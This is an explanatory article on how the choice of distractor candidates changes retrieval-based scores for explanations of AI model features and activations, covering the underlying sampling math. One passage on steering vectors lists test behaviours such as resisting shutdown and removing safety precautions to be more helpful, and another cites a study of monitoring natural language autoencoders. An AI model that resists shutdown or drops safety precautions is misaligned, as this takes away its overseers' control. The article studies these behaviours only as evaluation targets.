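# How the choice of candidates changes retrieval-based scores for explanations of AI models

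## What is a retrieval test of a model explanation?

A retrieval test of a model explanation measures whether a judge can use a short text about one part of an AI model to pick out that part from a list that also includes wrong candidates. The judge may be a person, a language model or a scoring function. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained models, rely on these tests because language models now write explanations far faster than people can check them.

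### Activations, neurons and features

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it produces an activation for each token position, a long vector of numbers that encodes what the model has computed up to that point. People can't understand an activation just by reading its numbers.

A neuron is one unit inside a layer. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) defines it as a single intermediate dimension of the layer's feed-forward network and counts it as firing when its value is positive. A single neuron often fires on several unrelated kinds of input, which makes it harder to describe than if it stood for one concept. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by using overlapping combinations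 of neurons.

Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to separate the concepts. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, describe an autoencoder as a network that learns to reproduce its input through an internal code. Training penalizes a sparse autoencoder when too many units of the code are active at once. Applied to a language model's activations, it produces a large dictionary of directions, called features, and represents each activation as a weighted sum of a few of them. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, worked with autoencoders of up to 262,000 features, of which fewer than 60 were non-zero at a time. Researchers test explanations of neurons and of these directions in much the same way, and the word "feature" can refer to either.

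### How a language model describes a feature

A sparse autoencoder's features have no names after training, so a person or a model has to name them by looking at the inputs on which each feature is most active. In 2023, OpenAI researchers automated this kind of labeling by having GPT-4 label all the neurons of an older model, GPT-2 XL. Many later pipelines build on that approach, according to Feldhus and Kopf.

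Paulo and colleagues pass 10 million tokens of web text through the model and record where each feature is active. For each feature they pick 40 snippets of 32 tokens each, put the active tokens between delimiters and list the activation strengths after each snippet. They give the snippets to another language model, the explainer, and ask for a concise description of what the marked tokens have in common. As a running example, suppose the snippets for one feature mark the words "Danube", "upstream" and "riverbank". The explainer might answer "mentions of rivers".

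Describing a million features at these settings costs about $200. The descriptions depend on which snippets the explainer is given. If it is given only those with the strongest activations, its descriptions are specific but miss much of what activates the feature more weakly. Using snippets from every tenth of the activation range can make the descriptions too broad to be useful. A newer method, *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), uses a fine-tuned language model to write the description from the feature's direction, without any snippets.

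### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder describes one whole activation instead of a recurring feature. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues built one from two modified copies of the model under study (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). One copy, the verbalizer, receives the activation in its prompt, in place of a word's vector, and writes an explanation of four or five short snippets. The other copy, the reconstructor, reads only that explanation and outputs a vector. The pair succeeds to the extent that this vector matches the original activation.

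Unmodified copies of the model produce nonsense, because the verbalizer has never been given an activation in place of a word. The researchers first trained both copies on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written of the text leading up to each activation. They then trained the two together, using regression on the squared error for the reconstructor and reinforcement learning for the verbalizer. The verbalizer's reward rises as the error falls, and a penalty keeps its wording close to the style of the summaries.

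The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the ratio of the squared reconstruction error to the squared error of always guessing the average activation. This fraction is typically between 0.3 and 0.4 after the warm start and between 0.6 and 0.8 after full training.

That objective doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. Given a passage about the Danube, such a system might correctly write that the passage is about European rivers, but then name a town that the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found false claims at a substantial rate, more often in specific details than in themes.

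### Why explanations need a score

Nobody can read hundreds of thousands of descriptions one by one, and activations have no known correct descriptions to compare them with. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's researchers do not know what thoughts an activation encodes, so they cannot directly check whether an explanation is accurate. Researchers therefore have to test an explanation by what a judge can do with it. They use the resulting scores to discard bad explanations, tune explainers and compare sparse autoencoders.

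The most common automated score is simulation. A language model reads the description and predicts how active the feature will be on every token of a text, and the score is the correlation between predicted and true activations. Results were poor at first: Feldhus and Kopf report that only about 1,000 of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons reached 0.8. Simulation also takes at least five times as much computation as the alternatives that Paulo and colleagues proposed. They asked a simpler question, whether the description lets a judge tell texts that activate the feature from texts that do not. Grading then means picking the right items out of a set, as a search engine does.

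### Three forms of the test

Every retrieval test has a candidate pool made up of a target, which the test counts as the right answer, and distractors, which it counts as wrong.

The judge may be given a description and asked to pick its source. For example, it reads "mentions of rivers", sees several features, each represented by texts that activate it, and must pick the one the explainer was describing. A natural language autoencoder describes an activation, which a judge cannot read, so a text from the same passage is used instead. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) gave a language model only the explanation and ten possible continuations of the passage, one of them genuine. The model chose correctly 96.6 to 99.0 percent of the time for four released autoencoders, compared with 10 percent for guessing.

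The test also runs in reverse, with the judge given a source and asked to choose its description. The judge sees the texts that activate the river feature and must pick "mentions of rivers" from a pool that also holds descriptions such as "mentions of lakes", "names of bridges" and "legal terms". The two directions penalise different faults. A vague description such as "words about nature" does badly when the judge is looking for a source, because it fits many features, but it can still be chosen when the judge is looking for a description if every other description in the pool fits worse.

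In *It Takes Two to Probe, Thousands to Retrieve*, Beňová, Gregor and Šimko (2026) tested CLIP, a model that scores how well an image and a caption match, on a standard photo collection. CLIP ranked a correct image first for 36 percent of captions and a correct caption first for 57 percent of images. However, each caption had one right answer among 5,000 images, whereas each image had five right answers among about 24,800 captions.

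Finally, the judge may have to read the description and decide for each text whether the feature is active on it, a task Paulo and colleagues call detection. In a variant called fuzzing, each text has some tokens marked, and the judge decides whether the marks are in the right place.

These tests can have several correct candidates, which complicates the scoring. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) describes a fuzzing run with twenty activating texts and five non-activating ones on Neuronpedia, a public website for features and their explanations. A judge that accepted every text would be right 80 percent of the time. Chen therefore uses balanced accuracy, the average of the share of activating texts that the judge accepts and the share of non-activating texts that it rejects. A judge that accepts every text scores 50 percent on this measure.

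### Scoring a ranked list

Suppose a judge reads the explanation "mentions of rivers" and scores how well each of five candidate features matches it. The judge sees only texts that activate each feature, so the names in the list are just for the reader.

| Rank | Candidate feature | Judge's score | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lakes | 0.81 | distractor |
| 2 | Rivers | 0.78 | target |
| 3 | Bridges | 0.52 | distractor |
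| 4 | Fishing | 0.44 | distractor |
| 5 | Court rulings | 0.06 | distractor |

We call the target's rank r and the number of distractors K, so the pool holds K + 1 candidates. Here r is 2 and K is 4.

Top-1 accuracy is the share of trials in which the target ranks first, and this trial counts as 0. Recall at k is the share of correct candidates that rank in the top k. With a single target, it is 1 when r is at most k and 0 otherwise, so recall at 3 is 1 in this trial. Mean reciprocal rank is the average of 1/r over all trials, and this trial contributes 1/2. The pairwise win rate is the share of distractors that the target outscores, (K + 1 − r)/K, which is 3/4 here.

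The chance level of each measure is its expected value when the candidates are ranked at random, so the target is equally likely to be in any of the K + 1 places.

| Measure | This trial | Chance level | Pool of 5 | Pool of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 accuracy | 0 | 1/(K + 1) | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Recall at 3 | 1 | 3/(K + 1) | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Mean reciprocal rank | 0.50 | (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(K + 1))/(K + 1) | 0.46 | 0.05 |
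| Pairwise win rate | 0.75 | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The measures also weight mistakes differently. Falling from first to second place lowers the reciprocal rank by 0.5, while falling from fourth to fifth lowers it by only 0.05. In a pool of five candidates, every lost place lowers the win rate by 0.25.

Only the win rate has a chance level that stays the same as the pool grows. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) uses it partly for this reason, under the name lineup AUC, and counts a tie as half a win. The rule for ties matters when a judge names one candidate and leaves the rest unranked. With eight distractors, a wrong choice means the target loses to one distractor and ties with the other seven, for a win rate of 7/16, or about 0.44. A right choice scores 1, and guessing averages 0.5. An average win rate of 7/16 therefore means that the judge never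 chose the target.

When several candidates are correct, as in detection, the win rate is the share of all correct-incorrect pairs that the judge puts in the right order. This is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) uses to score detection.

### The parts in terms of information retrieval

In the terms of information retrieval, the field behind search engines, the explanation is the query, the candidate pool is the collection of documents, and the labels that mark candidates as right or wrong are the relevance judgments. Paulo and colleagues draw this parallel for one of their scores, in which a small encoding model turns the description and the texts into vectors, and each text's similarity to the description is used to separate activating texts from the rest. If the judge has to choose a description instead,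 the source is the query and the explanations are the documents.

A search evaluation usually holds the queries fixed and grades the system that ranks the documents, whereas a retrieval test of an explanation holds the ranking system (the judge) fixed and grades the query, which is the explanation. Any weakness in the judge, the collection or the labels therefore affects the explanation's score.

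The labels also differ. In detection, they come from running the model, so they record whether the feature was active on a text. When the judge has to find a source, the label records only which feature the explainer was describing, so choosing a second river feature from the pool would count as a wrong answer.

### One explanation, two pools

Changing the candidates can change the scores even when the description, the target and the judge stay the same. If a feature for chess openings replaces lakes in the five-candidate example, the target moves up to first place. Recall at 3 stays at 1, and the other three measures rise to 1. If lakes stays but canals and floods replace fishing and court rulings, and the judge scores both new candidates above 0.78, the target drops to fourth. The win rate then falls to 0.25 and recall at 3 falls to 0.

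Measured differences can be nearly as large. Beňová and colleagues kept the captions, correct images and scoring model fixed and changed only where the wrong images came from. With CLIP, the correct image outscored 95.6 percent of randomly drawn images, 86.7 percent of those chosen by the benchmark's designers, and 77.4 percent of wrong images retrieved by other models. Each figure is a pairwise win rate with a chance level of 50 percent, so pools with the same chance level are not necessarily equivalent.

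The gap is wider for explanations of activations. Denamganaï asked judges to find the true account of a conversation among false ones, called distractors, and scored each judge on a scale from 0 percent, the level it reached with mismatched evidence, to 100 percent, a perfect ranking. For Qwen2.5-7B, judges working from the explanation, or from the activation through the reconstructor, scored 58 to 74 percent when the distractors were accounts of other conversations. They scored between 12 and about 18 percent when the distractors were copies of the true account with one or two claims changed.

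The choice of candidate texts also affects comparisons between sparse autoencoders. When van der Ben and colleagues broke down the variance of detection scores on the model Apertus-8B, the corpus that supplied the texts accounted for 50 percent and the design of the autoencoder for 11 percent. Some of the corpus effect may be genuine, since a feature can be specific to one kind of writing, but the scores were also unreliable between two collections of general web text. A detection score of 0.9 for "mentions of rivers" may reflect a precise description or distractors unrelated to water, and readers need to see the candidate texts to tell which.

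## How do current interpretability tests choose their candidates?

Researchers usually take distractors from material they already have: random passages from the same collection, descriptions of other features, or features that a method has set aside. They seldom deliberately choose distractors that resemble the target. The tests also differ in how many candidates the judge sees, how many are correct, and what the judge has to do with them.

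### Texts that activate a feature and texts that do not

In detection and fuzzing, the judge answers yes or no for each text, so adding texts in the same proportions does not change the chance level.

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a suite of evaluations for sparse autoencoders, includes a version of detection. For each of 1,000 features per autoencoder, a language model writes a description, and GPT-4o mini then predicts from it which of 14 text sequences activate the feature. Two of the 14 are the sequences that activate the feature most, two more come from a draw that favours strong activations, and the other ten are random. If none of the random sequences activated the feature, a judge that always answered "no" would be right about ten of the 14, or 71 percent. Random sequences are also easy to reject, so a judge given the vague description "words about water" would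 reject nearly the same ten as a judge given "mentions of rivers".

In *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) built a stricter set of candidates. They trained a language model, called a MAEM, to take a direction in activation space and write short texts that activate it strongly. To test whether such texts help an explainer, they ran detection on 512 features with 40 passages each. Twenty passages activate the feature at strengths spread over its range, ten leave it at zero, and ten are near misses, in which the feature responds but stays below the threshold at which the autoencoder counts it as active. They scored detection by balanced accuracy.

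Descriptions based on ordinary web passages scored 81.0 percent, those based on MAEM texts 68.0 percent, and those based on the output of a natural language autoencoder 66.8 percent. The judge rejected 91 percent of the non-activating passages, near misses included, when it had the web-based descriptions and 99 percent when it had the MAEM-based ones. The main difference was in how many activating passages it accepted, 71 percent with the web-based descriptions and 38 percent with the MAEM-based ones. De Schamphelaere and colleagues conclude that the distractors were easy for every method. They give a single rejection rate for both kinds of distractor, so the near misses may still have been harder than the rest. However, a near miss is close to the target only in activation strength, and its subject can be far from the description.

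Repeating the test with a second draw of passages moved the score of the web-based descriptions from 81.0 to 79.7 percent, while scoring the original passages a second time gave 81.1 percent. For the rarest quarter of features, the second draw lowered the score from 77.4 to 71.0 percent, although it covered only 99 of the 128 features. Which passages are drawn therefore has little effect on an average over hundreds of features, but it may considerably affect the scores for rare ones.

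### Finding the odd one out

Tests of this kind are older than language-model judges. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, trace them to a 2009 task in which Chang and colleagues asked people to spot the word that did not belong to a topic. Borowski and colleagues (2020) and Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) later showed people two images, only one of which strongly activated a given part of an image model, and asked them which one did. Someone guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. None of these tests uses a written explanation, so they measure whether people can grasp the feature itself.

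Paulo and Belrose adapted the idea to sparse autoencoders. The judge sees four passages that activate a feature and one intruder, which activates other features but not this one. The judge has to pick the intruder, so the usual roles are reversed and the passages that fit the feature are the distractors. All four activating passages come from the same tenth of the feature's activation range. The test marks their active tokens and about the same number of random tokens in the intruder. Across 56 features, people found the intruder 65 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing, and 78 percent of the time when the activating passages came from the strongest tenth.

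They then kept the format but used an intruder that also activated the feature, at a different strength from the other four passages. With four passages from the strongest tenth and an intruder from the weakest, Llama 3.1 70B chose correctly 51 percent of the time. With weak passages and a strong intruder, its accuracy fell to about 13 percent, below the 20 percent expected from guessing. One likely reason is that the model looked for the passage that fitted the feature least, which would lead it away from a strongly activating intruder. A score below chance usually means that the judge is using information, but in a way that leads to wrong answers with this particular pool.

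### Matching descriptions to texts

*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) splits each neuron's weights into directions called channels, each tied to a small set of related words, to separate the unrelated things the neuron responds to. A language model then describes every channel. The matching test starts from a text that strongly activates the neuron. The judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, chooses which of five channel descriptions best explains why the text activates it. The correct description belongs to the neuron's channel that lines up best with the model's activation on that text, and the four distractors describe channels of other neurons.

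Avrahamy and colleagues' channel descriptions scored 49 to 60 percent across four layers of two models, compared with 36 to 49 percent for descriptions based on sparse autoencoders and 20 percent for guessing. The distractors came from other neurons, whose channels will often concern other subjects, so a rough idea of the subject may be enough to succeed. Drawing the distractors from the same neuron would test whether the descriptions distinguish its channels. The researchers did check whether the channels were separate by removing one from the weights. The neuron stopped responding to that channel's texts but still responded to the rest.

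Another test checks whether an explanation matches what a feature makes the model write. In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) turned up the described feature while the model continued openings such as "I think", and did the same for two random features. A judge then picked which of the three sets of texts matched the explanation, so chance accuracy was 33 percent. Their trained explainer scored 38 to 77 percent across two layers in each of three models, and the default descriptions on Neuronpedia scored 33 to 69 percent.

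At layer 22 of Gemma 2 27B, all five methods scored between 33 and 40 percent. Perhaps every explanation was poor, or perhaps turning up the features left few recognisable traces in the text. A test that uses random features as distractors cannot distinguish between these causes. Adding texts from a feature with a known, obvious effect would help, because if the judge failed on those too, the intervention would be the likely cause.

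### Ten concepts for one steering vector

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to push its output towards some concept. De Schamphelaere and colleagues built such vectors for known concepts, so their test has a right answer that does not depend on an explainer, unlike most tests of explanations. The judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, reads up to eight texts that a method produced from the vector and picks the concept from a numbered list of ten.

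They chose the other nine concepts differently for each of two sets of vectors. The larger set comes from AxBench, a benchmark whose 500 concepts fall into three genres: text, code and mathematics. To make a vector, they took the average activation over 48 texts that show the concept and subtracted the average over 48 that do not. Concepts in the same genre share those 48 contrasting texts, which makes their vectors similar (median cosine similarity 0.73). The nine distractors are therefore drawn from the same genre. This stops the judge from succeeding just by telling prose from code, but the text genre is broad, with 334 concepts, and the rule does not select for similar meaning.

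The smaller set has 119 vectors for behaviours such as narcissism or resisting shutdown. The candidate pool for each vector contains the target behaviour, four random others, and the opposites of all five. The score depends on both recognising the behaviour and distinguishing it from its opposite, so a judge that always did the first but guessed at the second would score 50 percent. For a vector about removing safety precautions to be more helpful, a tool called the J-lens returned words including "freedom" and "restrictions". The judge recognised the subject but chose the opposite behaviour, which was endorsing oversight.

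| Texts shown to the judge | 334 text concepts | 119 behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| MAEM | 95.8% | 83.7% |
| Natural language autoencoder | 92.8% | 85.7% |
| J-lens, ten words summarised in prose | 85.3% | 71.4% |
| Corpus search, the closest passages in 10 million tokens | 61.4% | 51.3% |
| Genuine texts about the concept | 99.4% | 99.2% |
| Untrained model given the same vector | 19.5% | 13.2% |
| MAEM texts for a different vector | 0.0% | 4.0% |

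The 3-point gap between MAEM and the natural language autoencoder on text concepts is not statistically significant (p = 0.06), nor is the 2-point gap in the opposite direction on behaviours. Both methods score clearly higher than corpus search. With one text as evidence instead of eight, corpus search drops from 61.4 to 42.8 percent, while MAEM drops only to 93.7 percent.

Genuine texts serve as a ceiling because they show how well the judge separates the ten candidates when the evidence is good. The ceiling is nearly perfect for text concepts but falls to 82.8 percent for code and 50.0 percent for mathematics. Both methods scored lower on mathematics than on text, at 42.1 percent for MAEM and 50.0 percent for the natural language autoencoder, but the autoencoder matched the ceiling. There are only 38 mathematical concepts, so any pool of ten covers about a quarter of them, and the judge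 may be unable to tell some of the candidates apart.

The scores in the last row of the table are below the roughly 10 percent that a judge with no useful evidence should get. For this row, De Schamphelaere and colleagues gave the judge texts that MAEM had written for another vector and counted how often it still named the original concept. It never did for the text concepts, because in 97 percent of cases it named the concept that the texts were really about, which must therefore also have been on the list. For the behaviours, it named the texts' true source 86 percent of the time and the original 4 percent.

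This control is good evidence that the judge follows the texts. It does not estimate what a judge would score without information, because the candidates always included the texts' true source, which was a better answer than the target. Without the true source, the judge would have had to choose the closest of the ten candidates, and the score could have been above or below 10 percent. The untrained model's score is closer to the baseline one would want to subtract, though that model received the vector and may have expressed a little of it.

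### Distractors that a grouping left out

In the tests described so far, researchers set the rule for choosing distractors without looking at the output of the method under test. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) instead used a rule that depends on that output.

An attribution graph shows which features contributed to a model's next word and how they influenced one another. To make the graph readable, people sort features with similar meanings into groups. For the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", one group might hold the features for Texas. Annotating a graph by hand can take one to two hours, so Patel and colleagues had GPT-5 mini describe each feature and sort the descriptions into groups.

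One study compared its results with human groupings on 15 graphs. For each group, a language model summarised the descriptions of its members. A judge read the summary and ten feature descriptions, one from the group and nine from features of the same graph that the grouping had left out.

| Grouping | Features grouped per graph | Groups per graph | One feature from ten | Five texts from ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
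| Human | 33.7 | 6.6 | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| Automatic, 50 most influential features | 26.9 | 7.1 | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| Automatic, 200 most influential features | 88.5 | 8.1 | 81.9% | 81.7% |
| Automatic, all features | 207.5 | 8.3 | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random | not reported | not reported | 22.1% | 54.7% |
| Guessing | | | 10% | 50% |

Random groupings score 22 percent, more than twice the chance level of 10 percent. The summary of a group draws on the description of every member, including the one the judge has to find, so even a meaningless group's summary probably contains some information about its members. For this test, 22 percent is therefore a better baseline than 10 percent.

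The pools may also favour the automatic groupings, though Patel and colleagues did not measure this. They prompt the model to leave out weak or noisy features and purely grammatical ones, such as those for prepositions and punctuation. The features left out become the distractors, and a judge is very unlikely to mistake a feature for commas for a member of the Texas group. People grouped only about 34 of roughly 585 features per graph, so the features they left out may include many more about Texas. A judge could reasonably choose one of these, but the test would count it as wrong.

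The increase from 81.9 to 93.4 percent fits this account. Expanding the model from the top 200 features to all of them adds over a hundred features to the groups but hardly any new groups. Most of the related features are then in a group and can no longer be distractors.

Other results suggest that the pool does not fully explain the model's advantage. With only the top 50 features, the model groups fewer features than people do and still scores 80.8 percent. If features it never saw count as left out, its distractors should be about as confusing as those for the human groupings. The text test draws on the same left-out features and shows almost no gap, 81.8 against 83.2 percent. Part of the advantage may come from wording, because the model formed its groups from the same descriptions that the judge reads, while people can also use the prompt and the surrounding features.

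Patel and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, and the automatic groupings again scored more than 25 points higher on the one-from-ten test. The gap is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of GPT-5 mini as judge. However, the candidate pools still differ between the groupings. Testing both groupings on features that neither had grouped would remove that difference.

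### Candidates written from the explanation

He and colleagues also report an input score whose candidate pool depends directly on the explanation. A language model reads the explanation and writes five texts that should activate the feature and five that should not. The explanation passes if the first five activate the feature more strongly on average than the other five. Avrahamy and colleagues used 40 texts of each kind and required a statistically significant difference, which is much harder to achieve by luck.

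In both versions, an explanation that is too narrow can pass easily. Suppose the river feature has the explanation "mentions of the Danube". Texts about the Danube activate the feature, texts about cookery do not, and the pool is unlikely to contain a text about the Amazon, which would show that the feature also responds to other rivers. A fixed set of texts drawn from wherever the feature is active would include some texts about other rivers.

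A fixed set of candidates can still favour one method. In the detection test of De Schamphelaere and colleagues, the passages came from the same kind of web text as the examples used to produce the winning descriptions. They acknowledge that this favours those descriptions, and did not run the opposite test, with MAEM texts as the activating passages. The 13-point lead of the web-based descriptions therefore applies to finding activations in web text.

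### The designs compared

The table below sets the main designs side by side. "Correct" is the number of candidates that the test counts as right.

| Test | Candidates | Correct | Source of distractors | Judge | Chance | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection, Karvonen and colleagues | 14 texts | 4 | random sequences | GPT-4o mini | 71% for always answering "no" | one per autoencoder |
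| Detection, De Schamphelaere and colleagues | 40 texts | 20 | 10 with zero activation, 10 near misses | Claude Sonnet 5 | 50% | 81.0% web passages, 68.0% MAEM |
| Fuzzing, De Schamphelaere and colleagues | 40 texts with marked tokens | 20 | wrongly marked texts | Claude Sonnet 5 | 50% | 77.5% web passages, 64.4% MAEM |
| Intruder detection, Paulo and Belrose | 5 texts | 1 | texts that activate the feature | people | 20% | 65% |
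| Channel matching, Avrahamy and colleagues | 5 descriptions | 1 | channels of other neurons | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 20% | 49–60% channels, 36–49% autoencoders |
| Output test, He and colleagues | 3 sets of texts | 1 | two random features | GPT-5.4 mini | 33% | 38–77% trained explainer, 33–69% Neuronpedia |
| Steering vectors, De Schamphelaere and colleagues | 10 concepts | 1 | nine text concepts | GPT-5.6 Sol | 10% | 95.8% MAEM, 92.8% natural language autoencoder |
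| Feature groups, Patel and colleagues | 10 descriptions | 1 | features the grouping left out | GPT-5 mini | 10% | 66.6% human, 80.8–93.4% automatic |

The scores do not follow the chance levels. The highest score comes from a pool of ten candidates, and some of the lowest come from pools of three and five. Fuzzing and intruder detection also mark the candidate texts, and a judge can sometimes use those marks to find the answer without considering the meaning.

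### What papers leave unstated about their pools

Papers nearly always give the number of candidates and the chance level, but they are less specific about how the distractors were chosen. De Schamphelaere et al. name the genre of the nine other concepts but do not say how they picked those nine from the 333 available. He et al. call their two control features random but do not say whether they used the same two for every explanation of a given feature. If each method gets a new draw, part of the difference between the methods' scores is due to chance.

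Papers also rarely report whether anyone checked that the distractors were wrong. For the plant virus steering vector, for example, the judge matched the texts of every method except MAEM to "scientific research and medical conditions". The test counts this as an error, though that label could describe some texts about plant viruses.

Missing trials can also change the pool. When De Schamphelaere and colleagues tried Claude Sonnet 5 as a judge, its content filter blocked 66 percent of the MAEM bundles of eight texts and 29 percent of those from the natural language autoencoder, so they switched judges for the steering vectors. In their detection test, the explainer refused to describe some features, leaving 456 of the 512 for MAEM. They report a score of 68.0 percent without those features and 66.0 percent with each of them counted at chance. Readers need the second figure to tell how much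 a method gained from the features it skipped.

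## How does the score change when distractors are added?

Adding random distractors to a candidate pool lowers top-1 accuracy because each one might outscore the target. How fast accuracy falls depends on where the target would rank in the full collection the distractors are drawn from.

### From a full ranking to a small pool

Suppose a collection holds N items, such as all the features of a sparse autoencoder, and the target ranks R-th by the judge's scores. Then R − 1 items score above the target and N − R score below it. If K distractors are drawn at random from the rest of the collection, the target has the top score only when all K score below it. The probability of this is C(N − R, K) / C(N − 1, K), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

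A target that ranks 100th among 10,000 candidates has about a 91 percent chance of ranking first against 9 distractors drawn at random from the rest, a 37 percent chance against 99, and almost no chance against 999.

| Target's rank among 10,000 | 1 distractor | 9 distractors | 99 distractors | 999 distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 99.2% | 91.4% | 38.8% |
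| 100 | 99.0% | 91.4% | 37.2% | 0.003% |
| 1,000 | 90.0% | 38.8% | 0.003% | 0.000% |

The number of distractors determines which part of the full ranking the test measures. A target ranked about 740th has an even chance of coming first against 9 distractors. To have the same chance against 99 distractors, it must rank about 70th, and against 999, about 7th.

Researchers who evaluate recommender systems, which suggest products or films, know this problem well. *Widespread Flaws in Offline Evaluation of Recommender Systems* (Hidasi and Czapp, 2023) extends the formula to the chance of ranking in the top few places. A product that ranks 1,490th of 10,000 has a better than 90 percent chance of making the top 20 against 100 random products. *Towards Reliable Item Sampling for Recommendation Evaluation* (2022) describes the effect as a shift in the cut-off, with recall at k in a sampled pool roughly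 matching recall at a much larger k in the full ranking. Small samples give little information about the very top of the full ranking.

The formula is simpler if the same distractor can be drawn twice. *On Sampled Metrics for Item Recommendation* (Krichene and Rendle) points out that each draw then outranks the target with probability (R − 1)/(N − 1), independently of the others. The target therefore comes first with probability w to the power K, where w is its pairwise win rate against the whole collection. When the pool is much smaller than the collection, allowing repeats barely changes the result.

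The first formula can also use results from a large pool to calculate the expected score for a smaller one, without any new trials. In the five-candidate river example, the target outscored three of its four distractors and scored below lakes. If one distractor were drawn at random from those four, the target would rank first 75 percent of the time. This would fall to 50 percent with two distractors and 25 percent with three. If a benchmark publishes the target's rank in every trial, readers can therefore calculate the expected score for any smaller random pool.

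### Why the average win rate is not enough

The power rule works for a single target, but it underestimates the average score when targets have different win rates. Suppose half the targets win every pair and the other half win 80 percent of pairs, so the average win rate is 90 percent. With nine distractors, the first half always rank first and the second half rank first 13 percent of the time (0.8 to the ninth power), for an average of about 57 percent. Applying the rule to the average win rate gives only 39 percent (0.9 to the ninth power). With 99 distractors, the average is 50 percent, but the rule gives 0.003 percent.

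The shortcut of raising the average win rate to the power k − 1 gives too low a score whenever win rates differ between targets, because targets that almost never lose keep the average score high as the pool grows. Zheng, Achanta and Benjamini (2017), in *Extrapolating Expected Accuracies for Large Multi-Class Problems*, prove that the expected accuracy with k randomly drawn candidates is the average, over targets, of each target's win rate to the power k − 1. With an average win rate of 90 percent, ten-way accuracy can be anywhere from 39 percent, if all targets are equally hard, to 90 percent, if a tenth of them lose every pair and the rest lose none. Two explainers with the same average win rate can therefore have very different scores in a larger pool, and adding distractors can even reverse the order of two explainers.

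### Identifying images from brain activity

Neuroscientists faced the same question when they tried to identify which picture a person was looking at. In *Identifying natural images from human brain activity*, Kay, Naselaris and colleagues (2008) used a scanner to record two people's brain activity as they viewed 1,750 photographs. From these recordings, they modeled how each voxel, a small block of brain tissue, responds to a picture. They then showed the participants 120 new photographs, predicted the activity each should produce, and picked the photograph whose predicted activity correlated best with the measured activity. The measured activity corresponds to the explanation, and the new photographs are the candidate pool.

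The method picked the right photograph 92 percent of the time for one participant and 72 percent for the other, where guessing would give 0.8 percent. These figures were calculated from activity averaged over 13 viewings of each picture. With a single viewing, they fell to 51 and 32 percent.

Kay and colleagues varied the pool size by adding a library of 999 random photographs. For each measured pattern, they counted how many library images scored higher than the correct one and applied the sampling formula. For the first participant, accuracy fell from 92 percent with 100 candidates to 82 percent with 1,000. If every picture had been equally hard to identify, it would have fallen to about 43 percent. The decline was much smaller because most pictures scored higher than nearly every library image, and a minority caused most of the errors.

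For pools larger than the library, they had to extrapolate. They smoothed the 999 correlations for each measured pattern into a continuous curve and took h, the share of the area under the curve that lies above the correct image's correlation. The chance of success among s images is then (1 − h) to the power s − 1. They calculated this chance for each pattern before averaging, because raising an average to a power would give the wrong result. By this estimate, accuracy for the first participant would stay above 10 percent up to about 200 billion images. They also tested the method against a real set of six million images and found it accurate, but 200 billion is more than 30,000 times that number.

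They used the same extrapolation to compare two models of the voxels. With 120 candidate images, accuracy averaged 82 percent across the participants for the full model and 55 percent for a simpler one based only on where in the visual field each voxel responds. By extrapolation, accuracy would drop to 10 percent with about 3 billion candidate images for the full model and about 126,000 for the simpler one.

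### How far extrapolation can be trusted

Zheng and colleagues point out that this method's forecast depends heavily on how much smoothing the researcher applies. If the correct image beats all 999 library images, its win rate in the raw data is 100 percent, which would keep it in first place at any pool size. Only the smoothing gives it a chance of losing. They propose instead fitting a curve to the accuracies at all the smaller pool sizes and extending it to larger ones.

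They tried both methods on recognising printed Telugu characters, where they knew the true accuracy with 400 characters. The table shows forecasts from 20 and from 100 characters. For the older method, it shows results with one of the two smoothing rules they tried.

| Classifier | True accuracy with 400 | Curve fit, from 20 | Curve fit, from 100 | Smoothing, from 20 | Smoothing, from 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
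| Deep network | 98.6% | 96.1% | 98.4% | 49.0% | 89.1% |
| Logistic regression | 71.1% | 88.2% | 72.1% | 74.7% | 70.9% |
| Support vector machine | 54.5% | 67.3% | 59.7% | 51.6% | 43.7% |

Neither method is reliable for a twentyfold increase in the number of candidates. The curve fit does well for a fourfold increase, with errors of 0.2 to 5 points, though this result comes from a single draw of characters. The older method did better on a face-recognition task. It forecast accuracy for 1,672 people from 400 of them with a typical error of 2.4 points, compared with 5.0 for the curve fit. When the forecasts used only 100 people, the errors roughly doubled, to 5.3 points for the older method and 11.3 for the curve fit.

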